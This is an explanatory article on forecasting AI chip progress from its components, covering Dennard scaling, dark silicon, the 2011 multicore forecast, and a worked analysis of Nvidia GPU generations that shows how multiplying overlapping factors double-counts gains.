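# Forecasting AI hardware progress from its components: transistor counts, energy efficiency and speed

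## What hardware progress means and how it can be split into parts

In AI, hardware progress means the improvement over time of the chips on which developers train and run their models. A newer chip may do more calculations per second, per unit of electricity or per dollar than an older one. Forecasters follow these gains because the amount of calculation that goes into an AI model strongly affects what it can do.

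Many forecasts of future computing power extend a line fitted to the history of a single summary measure, such as calculations per second per dollar. Forecasters can instead split the progress into parts, forecast each one and recombine them. The parts are how many transistors a chip holds, how much work it does per unit of energy, how fast it runs and how well its design suits the task. Splitting is appealing because the parts run into different limits. For instance, transistors cannot shrink below the size of a few atoms, and a cooling system can carry away only so much heat. But the parts overlap, so a forecaster who recombines them carelessly counts the same improvement twice.

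### Inside a chip

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch whose on and off states stand for 1 and 0. Engineers wire transistors into circuits that store numbers or do arithmetic on them. Factories print these circuits in layers onto silicon discs called wafers, which takes hundreds of steps according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They then cut each wafer into rectangles called dies. A chip can be a single die or several dies joined in one package. Its transistor count is the density of transistors on the silicon, times the area of a die, times the number of dies. A process node is a generation of the manufacturing technology. It is named after a length in nanometres, though that length no longer matches any part of the transistor.

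A die usually holds many copies of the same few blocks. A core is a block that can carry out instructions. It contains arithmetic units, the circuits that add and multiply. A clock signal synchronizes the circuits. Its frequency is the number of cycles per second, so a chip running at 1 gigahertz (GHz) goes through a billion cycles each second.

Chips differ in how much of this machinery they devote to flexibility. A central processing unit (CPU) has a modest number of complex cores that can run almost any program. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has far more arithmetic units, which do similar calculations in parallel. Engineers developed GPUs to draw images, which takes many matrix multiplications, and neural networks also need these. Application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs) are less flexible still, with circuits fixed for one kind of job. *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*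 (Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, 2020), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses "AI chips" for GPUs, certain ASICs and a type of reconfigurable chip. All of these are faster and more efficient on AI calculations at the expense of speed and efficiency on others.

Lennart Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), a four-part series on forecasting computing power, divides any computer into logic, memory and interconnect. Logic performs the operations, memory holds the inputs and results, and the interconnect carries data between logic and memory. If the interconnect delivers data too slowly, the logic sits idle, and faster arithmetic units would only spend more time idle. An improvement in one element alone may therefore not make the whole computer faster.

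### Counting operations

The basic unit of work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of real numbers in the format computers use for them. FLOP/s is the number of FLOP performed per second. The two are easy to confuse. Heim compares a quantity of operations to a distance, which can be covered quickly or slowly. A machine that sustains a thousand trillion FLOP/s (one petaflop/s) for a whole day performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

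Even this unit is ambiguous. Neural networks mostly multiply numbers and add the results to a running sum, and many chips do both in one step. Heim notes that some people count this step as one operation and others count it as two, so two correct figures for the same chip can differ by a factor of two. Chip makers generally count it as two.

The number format matters as much. FP32, FP16, FP8 and FP4 represent each number with 32, 16, 8 and 4 bits. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data movement. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles a chip's throughput, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a November 2026 overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. A chip's headline figure can therefore double because its maker quoted a shorter format. To compare chips across formats, Epoch AI also uses a normalised measure, peak operations per second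 multiplied by the bit width. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 2,000 trillion in FP8 gets the same score in both formats.

Peak throughput, the figure on a data sheet, is the rate a chip would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy in every cycle. Real workloads reach only a share of it, called the utilisation, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra assumed to be about a third in a well-known forecast of AI timelines. Much of the shortfall comes from memory and interconnect, which have improved more slowly than arithmetic. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), which covers chips from the mid-2000s through 2025, finds that FP16 throughput doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took between 3.29 and 3.41 years to double. Over ten years, those rates compound to a factor of nearly 130 for arithmetic and about 8 for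 memory. A forecast of peak throughput therefore gives only an upper bound on real throughput, and utilisation can change with time.

The last two units concern energy. A joule is an amount of energy, and a watt is a rate of one joule per second. Operations per second per watt is therefore the same quantity as operations per joule, and energy efficiency means either. Analysts usually take a chip's thermal design power (TDP), the heat its cooling must be able to remove, as a proxy for the power it draws, though the chip may draw less on a given task.

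### Heim's case for several models

The usual shorthand for hardware progress is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People often restate it as a doubling of computing power, and the Stanford Emerging Technology Review describes a doubling of transistors as effectively a doubling of processing power. Heim objects that the first does not imply the second. Designers can use extra transistors for arithmetic units, memory or anything else, and only some of those uses make a given program faster.

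The objection matters for forecasts. Heim and colleagues assembled a dataset of 57 AI systems and found that the computation in final training runs doubled every 6.2 months from 2012 to mid-2021. Transistor counts grew much more slowly. A forecaster who equates hardware progress with Moore's law has to attribute the rest of the growth to spending, which several analysts think has a ceiling of around 1% of US GDP. On that reasoning, the growth must soon stop. Heim thinks this overstates the role of spending because it leaves out the switch to GPUs. The field adopted them after the image-recognition network AlexNet ran on GPUs in 2012, and transistor counts don't reflect what AI developers gained from the switch. If better hardware explains more of the past growth, spending is further from its ceiling.

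Heim does not say how much faster than Moore's law hardware improves, and the faster rate is only an "initial guess" in the series. The example behind it is a move from CPUs to GPUs, which a field can make only once, so a forecaster who treats the resulting gain as a lasting rate of growth will overestimate progress. Still, later measurements support the guess for individual chips. Besides the FP16 figure, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* reports a doubling time of 1.67 years for FP32, so throughput outpaced a two-year doubling even with the number format held fixed. The same paper finds that release prices also rose, doubling roughly every five years. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, which is slower than Moore's law.

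Heim's proposal is to use several models together, and the series sorts future progress into four categories:

- Progress within current technology, meaning digital computing with transistors on semiconductors. Smaller transistors belong here, as do new materials, specialised designs and faster communication between chips.
- Economies of scale. If innovation slows, a manufacturer can spread its research costs over more years of sales, and buyers can keep their chips for longer before something better replaces them. Computing then gets cheaper although the chips hardly improve.
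- New kinds of hardware, such as optical, quantum or neuromorphic (brain-inspired) computers. Heim expected alternatives to digital computing to matter little for AI in the ten years after 2021.
- Unknown unknowns, which Heim adds "just to be safe".

The second category is the least obvious and probably the most useful for a forecaster. If progress in chip design slows, computing can still keep getting cheaper, at least for a while, because the two sources of improvement partly replace each other. Heim summarizes this by saying that hardware will first get better and then cheaper.

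Heim acknowledges that the scheme is incomplete as a forecasting method. It offers a list of ideas rather than a concrete strategy for forecasting compute, and leaves the estimates for each category to later work. Even with those estimates, nobody could multiply the categories together to get the throughput of a chip in 2030, because they classify progress by its source and have no units. The first category also contains practically all the progress of the past fifty years, including trends that have moved at very different speeds.

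### Three curves for CPUs

A chart that Heim reproduces from Khan and Mann's CSET report shows those differences. It plots transistors per chip, efficiency and speed for CPUs, each as a multiple of its 1979 value.

The chart's transistor counts come from *Technological Progress*, a 2019 page by Max Roser and Hannah Ritchie at the statistics site Our World in Data. The efficiency curve comes from *Energy Efficiency of Computing* by Jonathan Koomey and colleagues. The speed curve is based on scores from SPECint, a standard set of test programs that do mostly whole-number arithmetic.

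Heim's main observation is that a Moore's-law doubling rate described efficiency and speed quite well until about 2005, after which CPU speed fell behind because Dennard scaling broke down. Dennard scaling is the rule that shrinking a transistor and its voltage together keeps power per unit of chip area constant. For forecasters, this shows that one measure can track another for decades and then stop. In 2000, about two decades of agreement would have supported forecasting CPU speed from transistor counts.

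Of the chart's three curves, only transistor count is a count of physical objects. Speed is a result of other improvements rather than a separate ingredient of progress, and efficiency is partly a result too. The speed curve shows SPECint scores, which measure how quickly a processor finishes real programs. The scores depend on the clock, the number of instructions per cycle, the memory and even the software that translates the programs for the machine. Efficiency is partly a result because it is performance divided by energy.

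The efficiency curve also needs a label specifying which kind of efficiency it shows. *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* (Koomey, 2016) distinguishes efficiency at peak output from efficiency in typical use, which for many devices depends mostly on how little power they draw while idle. A laptop's typical-use efficiency can improve greatly with no change in its peak-output efficiency. Owners of AI chips try to keep them busy around the clock, so peak-output efficiency is the more relevant measure for those chips.

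The chart is also limited because it covers CPUs, and a CPU's speed on whole-number programs is poor evidence of how fast a GPU multiplies matrices. Khan and Mann themselves say that an AI chip a thousand times as efficient as a CPU is equivalent to 26 years of CPU improvement at the pace of Moore's law. None of the three curves would show that gain.

### Two ways to calculate one number

For a single chip, two equations connect the parts exactly:

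peak throughput = arithmetic units × operations per unit per cycle × clock frequency

peak throughput = power × operations per joule

Both are true by definition. The first multiplies the total operations the circuits can do in a cycle by the number of cycles per second. The second multiplies joules per second by operations per joule, which gives operations per second.

The performance of Intel's 4004, the first single-chip microprocessor, can be split in two ways. *CPU DB*, a database of microprocessor history, lists the 1971 chip as running at up to 740,000 cycles per second, delivering 60,000 instructions per second and dissipating half a watt. If the processor is treated as one unit, its 60,000 instructions per second equal the clock rate multiplied by about 0.08 instructions per cycle, or roughly one instruction every twelve cycles. They also equal half a watt multiplied by 120,000 instructions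 per joule.

The same calculations work for a modern AI chip. Nvidia released the H100 in 2022, and Epoch AI still measures the world's AI computing capacity in H100 equivalents. Nvidia's specifications for the main server version list 528 tensor cores, which are arithmetic units for multiplying small matrices. Each performs 1,024 FP16 operations per cycle at a peak clock of 1.83 GHz, which gives a total of 989 trillion FLOP/s. The chip's TDP of 700 watts multiplied by its peak efficiency of 1.41 trillion operations per joule gives about the same total.

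The agreement is not evidence about the chip, because the efficiency figure was calculated by dividing the throughput by the power. The second identity is useful when the efficiency estimate has an independent source, because it then gives peak throughput without any knowledge of the chip's cores or clock. For example, Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's newer B200 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, and that a present-day AI chip draws around 1,000 watts. The A100 performs 0.78 trillion FP16 operations per joule, so a 1,000-watt chip with three times that efficiency should peak near 2,300 trillion FLOP/s.

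Comparing the H100 with its predecessor, the A100, shows what goes wrong when a forecaster mixes the two identities. The figures are Nvidia's for the server versions of both chips, and throughput is for FP16.

| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor cores | 432 | 528 | 1.22 |
| Operations per core per cycle | 512 | 1,024 | 2.00 |
| Clock frequency | 1.41 GHz | 1.83 GHz | 1.30 |
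| Thermal design power | 400 W | 700 W | 1.75 |
| Operations per joule | 0.78 trillion | 1.41 trillion | 1.81 |
| Peak throughput (FLOP/s) | 312 trillion | 989 trillion | 3.17 |
| Transistors | 54 billion | 80 billion | 1.48 |

Throughput grew by a factor of 3.17, which is the product of the first three rows and also of the next two. If a forecaster calculates the 3.17 gain from cores and clock, then multiplies by 1.81 because the new chip is also more efficient, the result is 5.7, which is 1.81 times too high. The 3.17 already includes the efficiency gain, which allowed Nvidia to run more arithmetic at a higher clock on only 1.75 times the power. Repeating the mistake over five such generations makes the forecast almost 20 times too high. Multiplying all three quantities in the CPU chart produces an even larger error. Transistors, efficiency and speed, with throughput standing for speed,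 give 1.48 × 1.81 × 3.17, or about 8.5, for a single generation.

The error can also go unnoticed when the result happens to be nearly right. If "speed" means clock frequency, the product of the gains in transistors, efficiency and speed is 1.48 × 1.81 × 1.30, or about 3.5, which is close to the true figure. The calculation wrongly includes efficiency and omits the redesign that doubled the work of each tensor core, and in this generation the two mistakes nearly cancel. They would not cancel in a generation without such a redesign.

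A forecaster can avoid the problem by multiplying only within one identity. Transistor counts belong in the first, where they limit how many arithmetic units fit on the chip. Efficiency belongs in the second, where it combines with power supply and cooling to limit how many operations per second the chip can sustain. A chip has to stay within both limits, so if running all its arithmetic units at full clock speed would need more power than the cooling can handle, the designer must lower the clock speed, leave some units idle or reduce the energy used per operation.

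## Why the three trends rose together until about 2005 and then separated

For decades, each new generation of transistors was smaller, switched faster and used less energy, so transistor counts, speed and efficiency rose together. In the early 2000s, manufacturers could no longer lower the voltage in proportion to transistor size, and the three trends diverged.

### What a smaller transistor gains

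Switching a transistor means moving electric charge onto or off the parts it connects to. How much charge depends on their capacitance, the charge they hold per volt. The energy needed is proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage, because a higher voltage means both more charge and more energy per unit of charge. The power that a chip spends on switching is therefore:

switching power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency

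Activity is the share of the circuits that switch in an average cycle. Voltage has the largest effect because power is proportional to its square, so lowering the voltage by 30% roughly halves the power even if nothing else changes.

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when a manufacturer shrinks a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor. The electric field inside the transistor then stays constant, so the smaller device works in the same way as the larger one. Suppose that one generation multiplies every length by 0.7:

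- Capacitance is proportional to area divided by the thickness of the insulating layer, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7 / 0.7 = 0.7.
- Voltage also falls to 0.7, so the energy per switch falls to 0.7 × 0.7² = 0.34.
- The charge to be moved falls to 0.49 and the current that moves it falls to 0.7, so the delay falls to 0.7. The clock can run about 1.4 times as fast.
- Each transistor takes up 0.49 of its former area, so about twice as many fit on the same silicon.

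The power per transistor falls to 0.49 of what it was (0.34 × 1.43). Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the power per unit of area doesn't change. A chip of the same size can do about 2.9 times as many operations per second (2.04 × 1.43) without producing more heat, which makes it about 2.9 times as energy-efficient.

The result is much worse if the manufacturer shrinks the transistor but keeps the voltage fixed:

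| Change in one generation | Voltage × 0.7, faster clock | Voltage fixed, faster clock | Voltage fixed, old clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Energy per switch | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Clock frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Power per area | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

More than thirty years after the original paper, *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) derived the same rule for fixed voltage and projected that power density would rise fourfold over two generations. Keeping the clock speed constant reduces this rise, but the chip still gets hotter because the number of transistors doubles each generation while the energy per switch falls by only 30%.

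Chip makers never followed the 1974 rule exactly. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) traces microprocessor voltage back to the 1980s. Manufacturers kept it at 5 volts for four generations, until the mid-1990s. They could do this because they had just moved to CMOS, a type of circuit that draws current mainly while it switches, and a CMOS processor used about a tenth of the power of its predecessor. From the mid-1990s until the 130 nm node, voltage fell roughly in proportion to transistor size.

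Even so, power density rose by a factor of 30 in this period, mostly because designers roughly doubled clock frequency with each generation, while the transistors alone allowed a rise of only 1.4 times. They did this partly by dividing each instruction into more and shorter steps, so that less had to happen in each cycle. The speed trend before 2005 therefore depended partly on a rise in power density that the limits of cooling would have ended anyway. If voltage had kept falling, speed gains would still have slowed, though less abruptly.

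### Why voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal, the gate, exceeds its threshold voltage. It switches quickly only if the supply voltage is well above the threshold, so to lower the supply voltage without losing speed, manufacturers have to lower the threshold too.

But transistors never turn off completely. Some current leaks through below the threshold voltage, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. How sharply the current drops below the threshold depends on temperature, so shrinking the transistor doesn't make the drop sharper. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Dennard noted this limit in 1974. It hardly mattered then, because thresholds were high enough to keep leakage tiny.

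By the early 2000s, leakage mattered a great deal. According to Dennard and colleagues, lowering the threshold voltage by about 100 millivolts increases leakage tenfold at a chip's operating temperature. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that the best threshold for a simple circuit at the 90 nm node with a 1-volt supply is 182 millivolts. Scaling dimensions and voltages by another factor of 0.7 would lower that threshold to 127 millivolts, so each transistor would leak about 3.5 times as much, and the same area would hold twice as many transistors.

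Manufacturers could still have lowered chip voltages, but the chips would have been slower or wasted more power. The 2006 paper puts the turning point at the 90 nm generation, when supply voltages were 1 to 1.2 volts. Beyond it, lowering both voltages would have raised the total power needed for the same performance. Horowitz and colleagues likewise describe the high leakage of new chips as intentional. Designers accept some leakage to save switching energy, and the balance is best when leakage power is about 30% of switching power.

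The insulating layer under the gate caused a separate problem. Dennard's rule requires this layer to get thinner along with everything else, but electrons can pass through a very thin insulator, an effect called tunnelling. Thompson, Packan and Bohr, who worked at Intel, had warned in *MOS Scaling* that the usual material, silicon dioxide, would reach this limit. Manufacturers later replaced it with materials that work at a greater thickness, which reduced tunnelling but did not solve the threshold problem.

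The trends separated over several years, so 2005 is only an approximate date. Horowitz and colleagues put the slowdown in voltage scaling at the 130 nm node, or at 180 nm for the fastest processors, while *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era*, a 2013 article on the limits of adding cores, dates the end of Dennard scaling to the 90 nm node.

### Slower clocks, more cores and idle silicon

Designers now had more transistors than they could run at full speed without using too much power. In MIRI's 2013 interview *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon*, the computer scientist describes holding or lowering the clock frequency as one way to keep power down. The industry also began to put several cores on each chip to use the extra transistors without speeding up any single core.

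Suppose a chip has four cores running at 2 GHz, and the manufacturer shrinks its transistors for two generations at a fixed voltage. Sixteen cores now fit in the same area, but the energy per switch has halved, so the same power supports only twice as much work per second. The designer can get that doubled output by running four cores at 4 GHz, eight at 2 GHz or all sixteen at 1 GHz, leaving any other cores idle.

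The slow option also uses less energy per operation, which this arithmetic omits, because a core with a slower clock can run at a lower voltage. Horowitz and colleagues therefore recommend parallel designs, in which two units at half speed can do the work of one at full speed with less power, as long as the task divides neatly. Dennard and colleagues projected in 2006 that moving from the 65 nm node to the 32 nm node with a modest voltage reduction would allow four times as many processors per chip, each about 32% faster, at the same total power. They assumed that engineers would solve the problem of small random differences between transistors, which do the most harm at low voltage.

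Esmaeilzadeh uses "dark silicon" to mean the fraction of a chip that has to stay off at all times because power is limited. *Dark Silicon* (Butler, 2013) summarizes the case for GreenDroid, a research design whose creators claimed that a typical mobile chip running on 3 watts could switch only 1% of its circuits at full frequency. They proposed using the plentiful transistors in the dark area to save scarce power, by filling it with 100 specialized cores, and expected to use 11 times less energy at the same or better performance.

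Because designers had these options, transistor counts kept rising exponentially for well over a decade after Dennard scaling ended. Moore's law in its literal sense therefore did not need Dennard scaling, but using all the new transistors at full speed did. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without Dennard scaling, chips would eventually have melted as manufacturers added transistors. That is true only if all the transistors switch as often and as fast as before.

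### The 2011 forecast

*Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2011) forecast how much the industry could still gain by adding cores. It built the forecast from components, combining three models to cover the five generations from 45 nm to 8 nm.

The device model gives the clock frequency and power of a given circuit at each node. In its optimistic version, taken from the industry's shared technology roadmap (the ITRS), frequency rises 31% and power falls 35% per node. In its conservative version, based on predictions by Shekhar Borkar, frequency rises only 6% and power falls 23% per node.

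The core model gives the least power and area that a core needs to reach a given speed. The researchers fitted it to 20 Intel and AMD processors made at 45 nm. On the fitted curve, doubling a core's benchmark score from 20 to 40 roughly triples its power, from about 10 watts to 30.

The multicore model calculates how many cores a chip can have and how much they speed up real programs. The number of cores is the smaller of the numbers allowed by the area and power budgets. The researchers kept both budgets at the level of a four-core Intel chip from 2008, with 111 square millimetres and 125 watts for the cores. They then applied Amdahl's law, under which the part of a program that cannot run in parallel limits the gain from extra cores. If 5% of a program has to run step by step, no number of identical cores can make it more than 20 times as fast as one core. The researchers searched for the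 best design for each of 12 test programs.

Doubling performance every generation would have produced a 32-fold gain after five generations. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues projected an average gain of 7.9-fold in the optimistic scenario and 3.7-fold in the conservative one. Using the roadmap's figures, they also found that 21% of the chip would be dark at 22 nm and more than half at 8 nm.

Power was only part of the reason. Even with the power budget raised to 500 watts, eight of the 12 programs sped up no more than tenfold, because they didn't have enough parallel work. Some of the "dark" area in the forecast was therefore idle because the software could not use it, not because the chip could not power it. By contrast, one program draws images by ray tracing, which follows many rays of light independently. The best 8 nm design for that program had 4,864 cores and only 8% dark silicon.

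The power limit is clearest when programs are highly parallel. With 99% of every program parallel and the power budget still at 125 watts, the best speedup in the conservative scenario was 6.3. The device model alone gives nearly the same figure. By 8 nm, a circuit runs 1.34 times as fast on 0.22 of the power, so it does about 6.1 times as much work per joule. Throughput at constant power can therefore rise only about sixfold unless designers find more efficient cores, even though the number of transistors rises 32-fold.

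### How the forecast has fared

The conservative device model was more accurate than the roadmap, as Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues expected. The roadmap's figures implied that one of Intel's 3 GHz cores would reach 11.78 GHz at 8 nm, but the H100, made on a newer process, peaks at 1.83 GHz. The conservative schedule was also about right, since it put the 8 nm node in 2018, and by 2019 Sun, Agostini and colleagues had counted eight GPUs made at 7 nm (*Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data*).

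AI chips have not stayed within the fixed power budget. Gwennap writes in *It's Getting Hot In Here* that 300 watts was once considered the upper limit for high-end chips, but that some newer ones exceed 900. Customers were willing to pay for better cooling. This does not refute the forecast, which was about what a chip could do within 125 watts, but anyone who used it to predict the performance of the best available chip would have guessed too low.

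Large areas of permanently dark silicon were also only one possible outcome. Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar disputed the idea within months in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* (2011). In 2014 an engineer at the chip designer ARM still cited projections that about a third of a chip would be dark at 20 nm, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Is Dark Silicon Wasted Silicon?* But a manufacturer has little reason to pay for silicon it can never use. Smaller chips were more likely, according to the 2013 article on the forecast, and another article in Semiconductor Engineering describes designers using smaller chips, or several small dies in one package, instead of powering down large areas.

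For AI at least, the forecast's largest omission was redesign. It covered general-purpose programs on the kinds of cores that existed in 2011. The CCC Blog quotes the computer scientist David Patterson, who accepted that dark silicon was real but doubted the pessimistic conclusion, calling the work one of those "If we don't innovate, we're all going to die" papers. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues did say that radically different designs could beat their projections. Neural networks suit such designs unusually well because matrix multiplication, like ray tracing, divides easily into parallel work. The National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025) summarizes a keynote in which Bill Dally of Nvidia said that today's AI chips are more than 1,000 times as efficient as their predecessors. That figure isn't comparable with the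 forecast's 3.7, which concerns ordinary programs and a shorter period, but it suggests how much improvement a forecast based on existing cores can leave out.

### Measurable separately, but not independent

While Dennard scaling lasted, all three trends depended on how fast transistors shrank. If each generation divides all lengths by 1.4, speed rises by a factor of 1.4, density by 1.4² and efficiency by 1.4³. A forecaster therefore needed to predict only the rate of shrinkage, and could estimate any two of the trends from the third.

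Since about 2005 they have needed separate forecasts. Shrinking still raises the transistor count, but it improves efficiency much less than before, and the clock is largely a choice that designers make within a power budget. It is tempting to call the three "separate drivers" of progress. They are separate in the sense that an analyst can measure each one and fit a trend to it. They are not independent, because the switching-power formula still connects them:

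switching power = number of transistors × activity × energy per switch × clock frequency

Once a forecaster chooses values for power, transistor count and energy per switch, the formula limits the product of activity and clock frequency. If the count doubles, energy per switch falls by 30% and power stays constant, that product must also fall by about 30%. Suppose someone in 2005 had extended the trends in both transistor count and clock frequency for five generations, and correctly expected voltage to stay about the same. They would have forecast an impossible processor that needed more than 3,000 watts, up from 100.

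The same problem affects forecasts with probabilities. If a forecaster draws transistor count, clock speed and efficiency independently from separate ranges, some draws will combine many transistors, a fast clock and poor efficiency, which no cooling system could handle. Independent draws can also make the overall range too narrow. A delay in the next process node would hold back both transistor counts and efficiency, but independent draws often pair a bad result for one with a good result for the other.

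Sun and colleagues examined 4,031 CPUs and GPUs and found that the power per area of GPUs stayed within a fairly narrow range at most nodes, although it was unusually high at 7 nm. They interpret this as evidence that Dennard scaling generally held for GPUs until recently. But power per area can also stay steady because designers adjust their chips to stay within a cooling limit, so it doesn't show that transistors are still improving as Dennard's rule predicts. Sun and colleagues credit some of the stability to circuits that lower the voltage and clock speed or stop the clock in idle parts of the chip.

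From the A100 to the H100, power grew by a factor of 1.75, transistor count by 1.48 and clock frequency by 1.30. The average energy per transistor per cycle therefore fell by only about 9% (1.75 / (1.48 × 1.30) ≈ 0.91), yet operations per joule rose by a factor of 1.81. Most of that gain came from the chip's design, which got 1.65 times as many operations out of each transistor in each cycle. These figures are rough, partly because many transistors hold data instead of doing arithmetic, but a forecaster who had predicted the H100's efficiency from the energy its transistors use would have missed most of the improvement.

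## Transistor counts: density, chip area and number of dies

Transistor counts kept rising after Dennard scaling ended, but manufacturers now achieve the increase differently. A chip's transistor count is the product of density, die area and number of dies, and each has its own limit. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, broke the growth into similar factors in 1975, so we can check how well such a forecast worked.

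### What Moore claimed

Moore's original claim was about cost. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, observed that adding components to a chip at first makes each one cheaper, because they share the same silicon and package. Past a certain number, so many chips are defective that the cost per component rises again. The number that minimized the cost per component was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling roughly every year. Moore projected that rate forward ten years, to 65,000 components in 1975. The two-year doubling that people now call Moore's law came later.

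Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, found that the most complex chips had stayed close to the line. Growth since the first planar transistor of 1959, which counts as one component, came to about 65,000-fold. Moore divided it into three factors:

- Larger dies contributed a factor of about 20.
- Finer lines and spacings contributed about 32.
- "Circuit and device cleverness" contributed about 100. Designers had learned to waste less area on wiring and on the gaps that isolate components from each other.

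Moore measured only the first two factors. The third is 65,000 divided by 20 × 32, so any errors in the first two also affect it.

Moore expected dies to keep growing and lines to keep getting finer, but the gains from cleverer design were nearly exhausted. In the densest chip of the day, a memory made of charge-coupled devices (CCDs), the components already sat side by side, and Moore thought better layouts could add at most another factor of four. He therefore forecast that the doubling of component counts would slow to about every two years by the end of the decade.

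Twenty years later, *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (Moore, 1995) compared this forecast with what had happened and found that the slowdown had begun immediately. Moore had forecast a later slowdown because Intel was developing denser CCD memories, but these never reached the market because stray particles from the packaging material corrupted their data. Moore concluded that extrapolating the product of die size and finer dimensions would have given a better forecast.

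A 640-fold increase over 16 years is a doubling every 1.7 years. From the 1975 chip's 32,000 components, that rate gives about 100 million by 1995, while a two-year doubling gives 33 million. The 64-megabit memory that Moore expected in 1995 or 1996 needs at least 67 million transistors. Extending the old annual doubling would have given 34 billion. By splitting the trend, Moore avoided an error of several hundredfold. His smaller remaining error came from inside knowledge of a few products.

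### Nvidia's chips from 2016 to 2026

The same accounting works for AI chips. *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024) lists transistor counts and die areas for four generations, from the V100 to the B200. The P100's figures come from Nvidia's specifications. Nvidia says the newest generation, Rubin, has 336 billion transistors on two dies, and *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (HWCooling, 2026) puts each die at around 800 square millimetres. Rubin is already selling in volume, as shown by the quarterly sales reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

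| Chip | Process | Transistors | Dies × area (mm²) | Millions per mm² | Growth in count | Density × area × dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 16 nm | 15.3 billion | 1 × 610 | 25 | | |
| V100 (2017) | 12 nm | 21.1 billion | 1 × 815 | 26 | 1.38 | 1.03 × 1.34 × 1 |
| A100 (2020) | 7 nm | 54.2 billion | 1 × 826 | 66 | 2.57 | 2.53 × 1.01 × 1 |
| H100 (2022) | 4N | 80 billion | 1 × 814 | 98 | 1.48 | 1.50 × 0.99 × 1 |
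| B200 (2024) | 4NP | 208 billion | 2 × about 800 | 130 | 2.60 | 1.32 × 0.98 × 2 |
| Rubin (2026) | N3P | 336 billion | 2 × about 800 | 210 | 1.62 | 1.62 × 1 × 1 |

Over the decade, the transistor count rose 22-fold, as density rose 8.4-fold, die area rose 1.3-fold and the number of dies went from one to two. The total count doubled every 2.2 years, close to Moore's law, but the count per die doubled only every 2.9 years. A forecaster who extends the 2.2-year doubling is therefore assuming that Nvidia will keep adding dies.

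### Why dies stopped growing

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate, the reticle, to project the pattern onto the wafer one rectangle at a time. Today's machines can expose a rectangle of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, and a die normally has to fit inside it. The V100 came close to this limit in 2017, and die area has contributed nothing to the growth in transistor counts since.

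Nvidia could have started joining smaller dies earlier. Tirumala and Wong explain that it preferred to first make each die as large as the reticle allowed, because circuits on the same die can exchange more data, with less delay and less energy, than circuits on separate dies. The disadvantage is that a larger die is more likely to contain a defect, which is the same problem behind Moore's cost curve.

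Nvidia had reached the reticle limit, the maximum size of a single die, so it built the B200 from two dies in one package, joined by a link that carries 10 terabytes per second. Such links let a package exceed the limit, which All About Circuits describes them as having negated, but they don't increase the number of transistors made from each wafer. A developer who buys one package with two dies gets about as much silicon as one who buys two packages with one die each. The die count therefore matters much more for forecasting the performance of a packaged chip than for forecasting the world's supply of computing power, which also depends on packaging capacity.

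TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures all the chips in the table, already produces packages with 5.5 times the area of a reticle. It has scheduled a 14-reticle version for 2028, with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 stacks of memory (TSMC, 2026).

Such plans often slip. TSMC (2025) had scheduled volume production of SoW-X, a wafer-sized system, for 2027, but a year later the company expected a 40-reticle version in 2029. Nvidia also seems to have abandoned its plan for four dies. *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 2026) attributes the reported decision to manufacturing concerns. *曝英伟达4芯片Rubin Ultra“发布仅三个月后就遭取消”引热议* (龙, 2026) relays a more specific explanation, that the base of the package warped and the dies no longer made full contact with it. Nvidia had not commented, and some critics called the story old or misleading.

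### Node names and foundry figures

If a die's area can't grow, fitting more transistors on it requires higher density, and the names of process nodes are a poor guide to density. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* explains that a 130 nm chip had features 130 nm across. When shrinking features became harder, manufacturers raised density in other ways, such as building transistors upwards, but marketers kept giving new nodes smaller numbers. At the "3 nm" node, the industry's shared roadmap puts neighbouring gates 48 nm apart and the closest wires 24 nm apart.

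Treating process node names as lengths leads to large errors. Nvidia's transistor density rose by a factor of 1.03 from the 16 nm P100 to the 12 nm V100. If the names were lengths, the increase should have been a factor of 1.78, because density rises with the inverse square of length.

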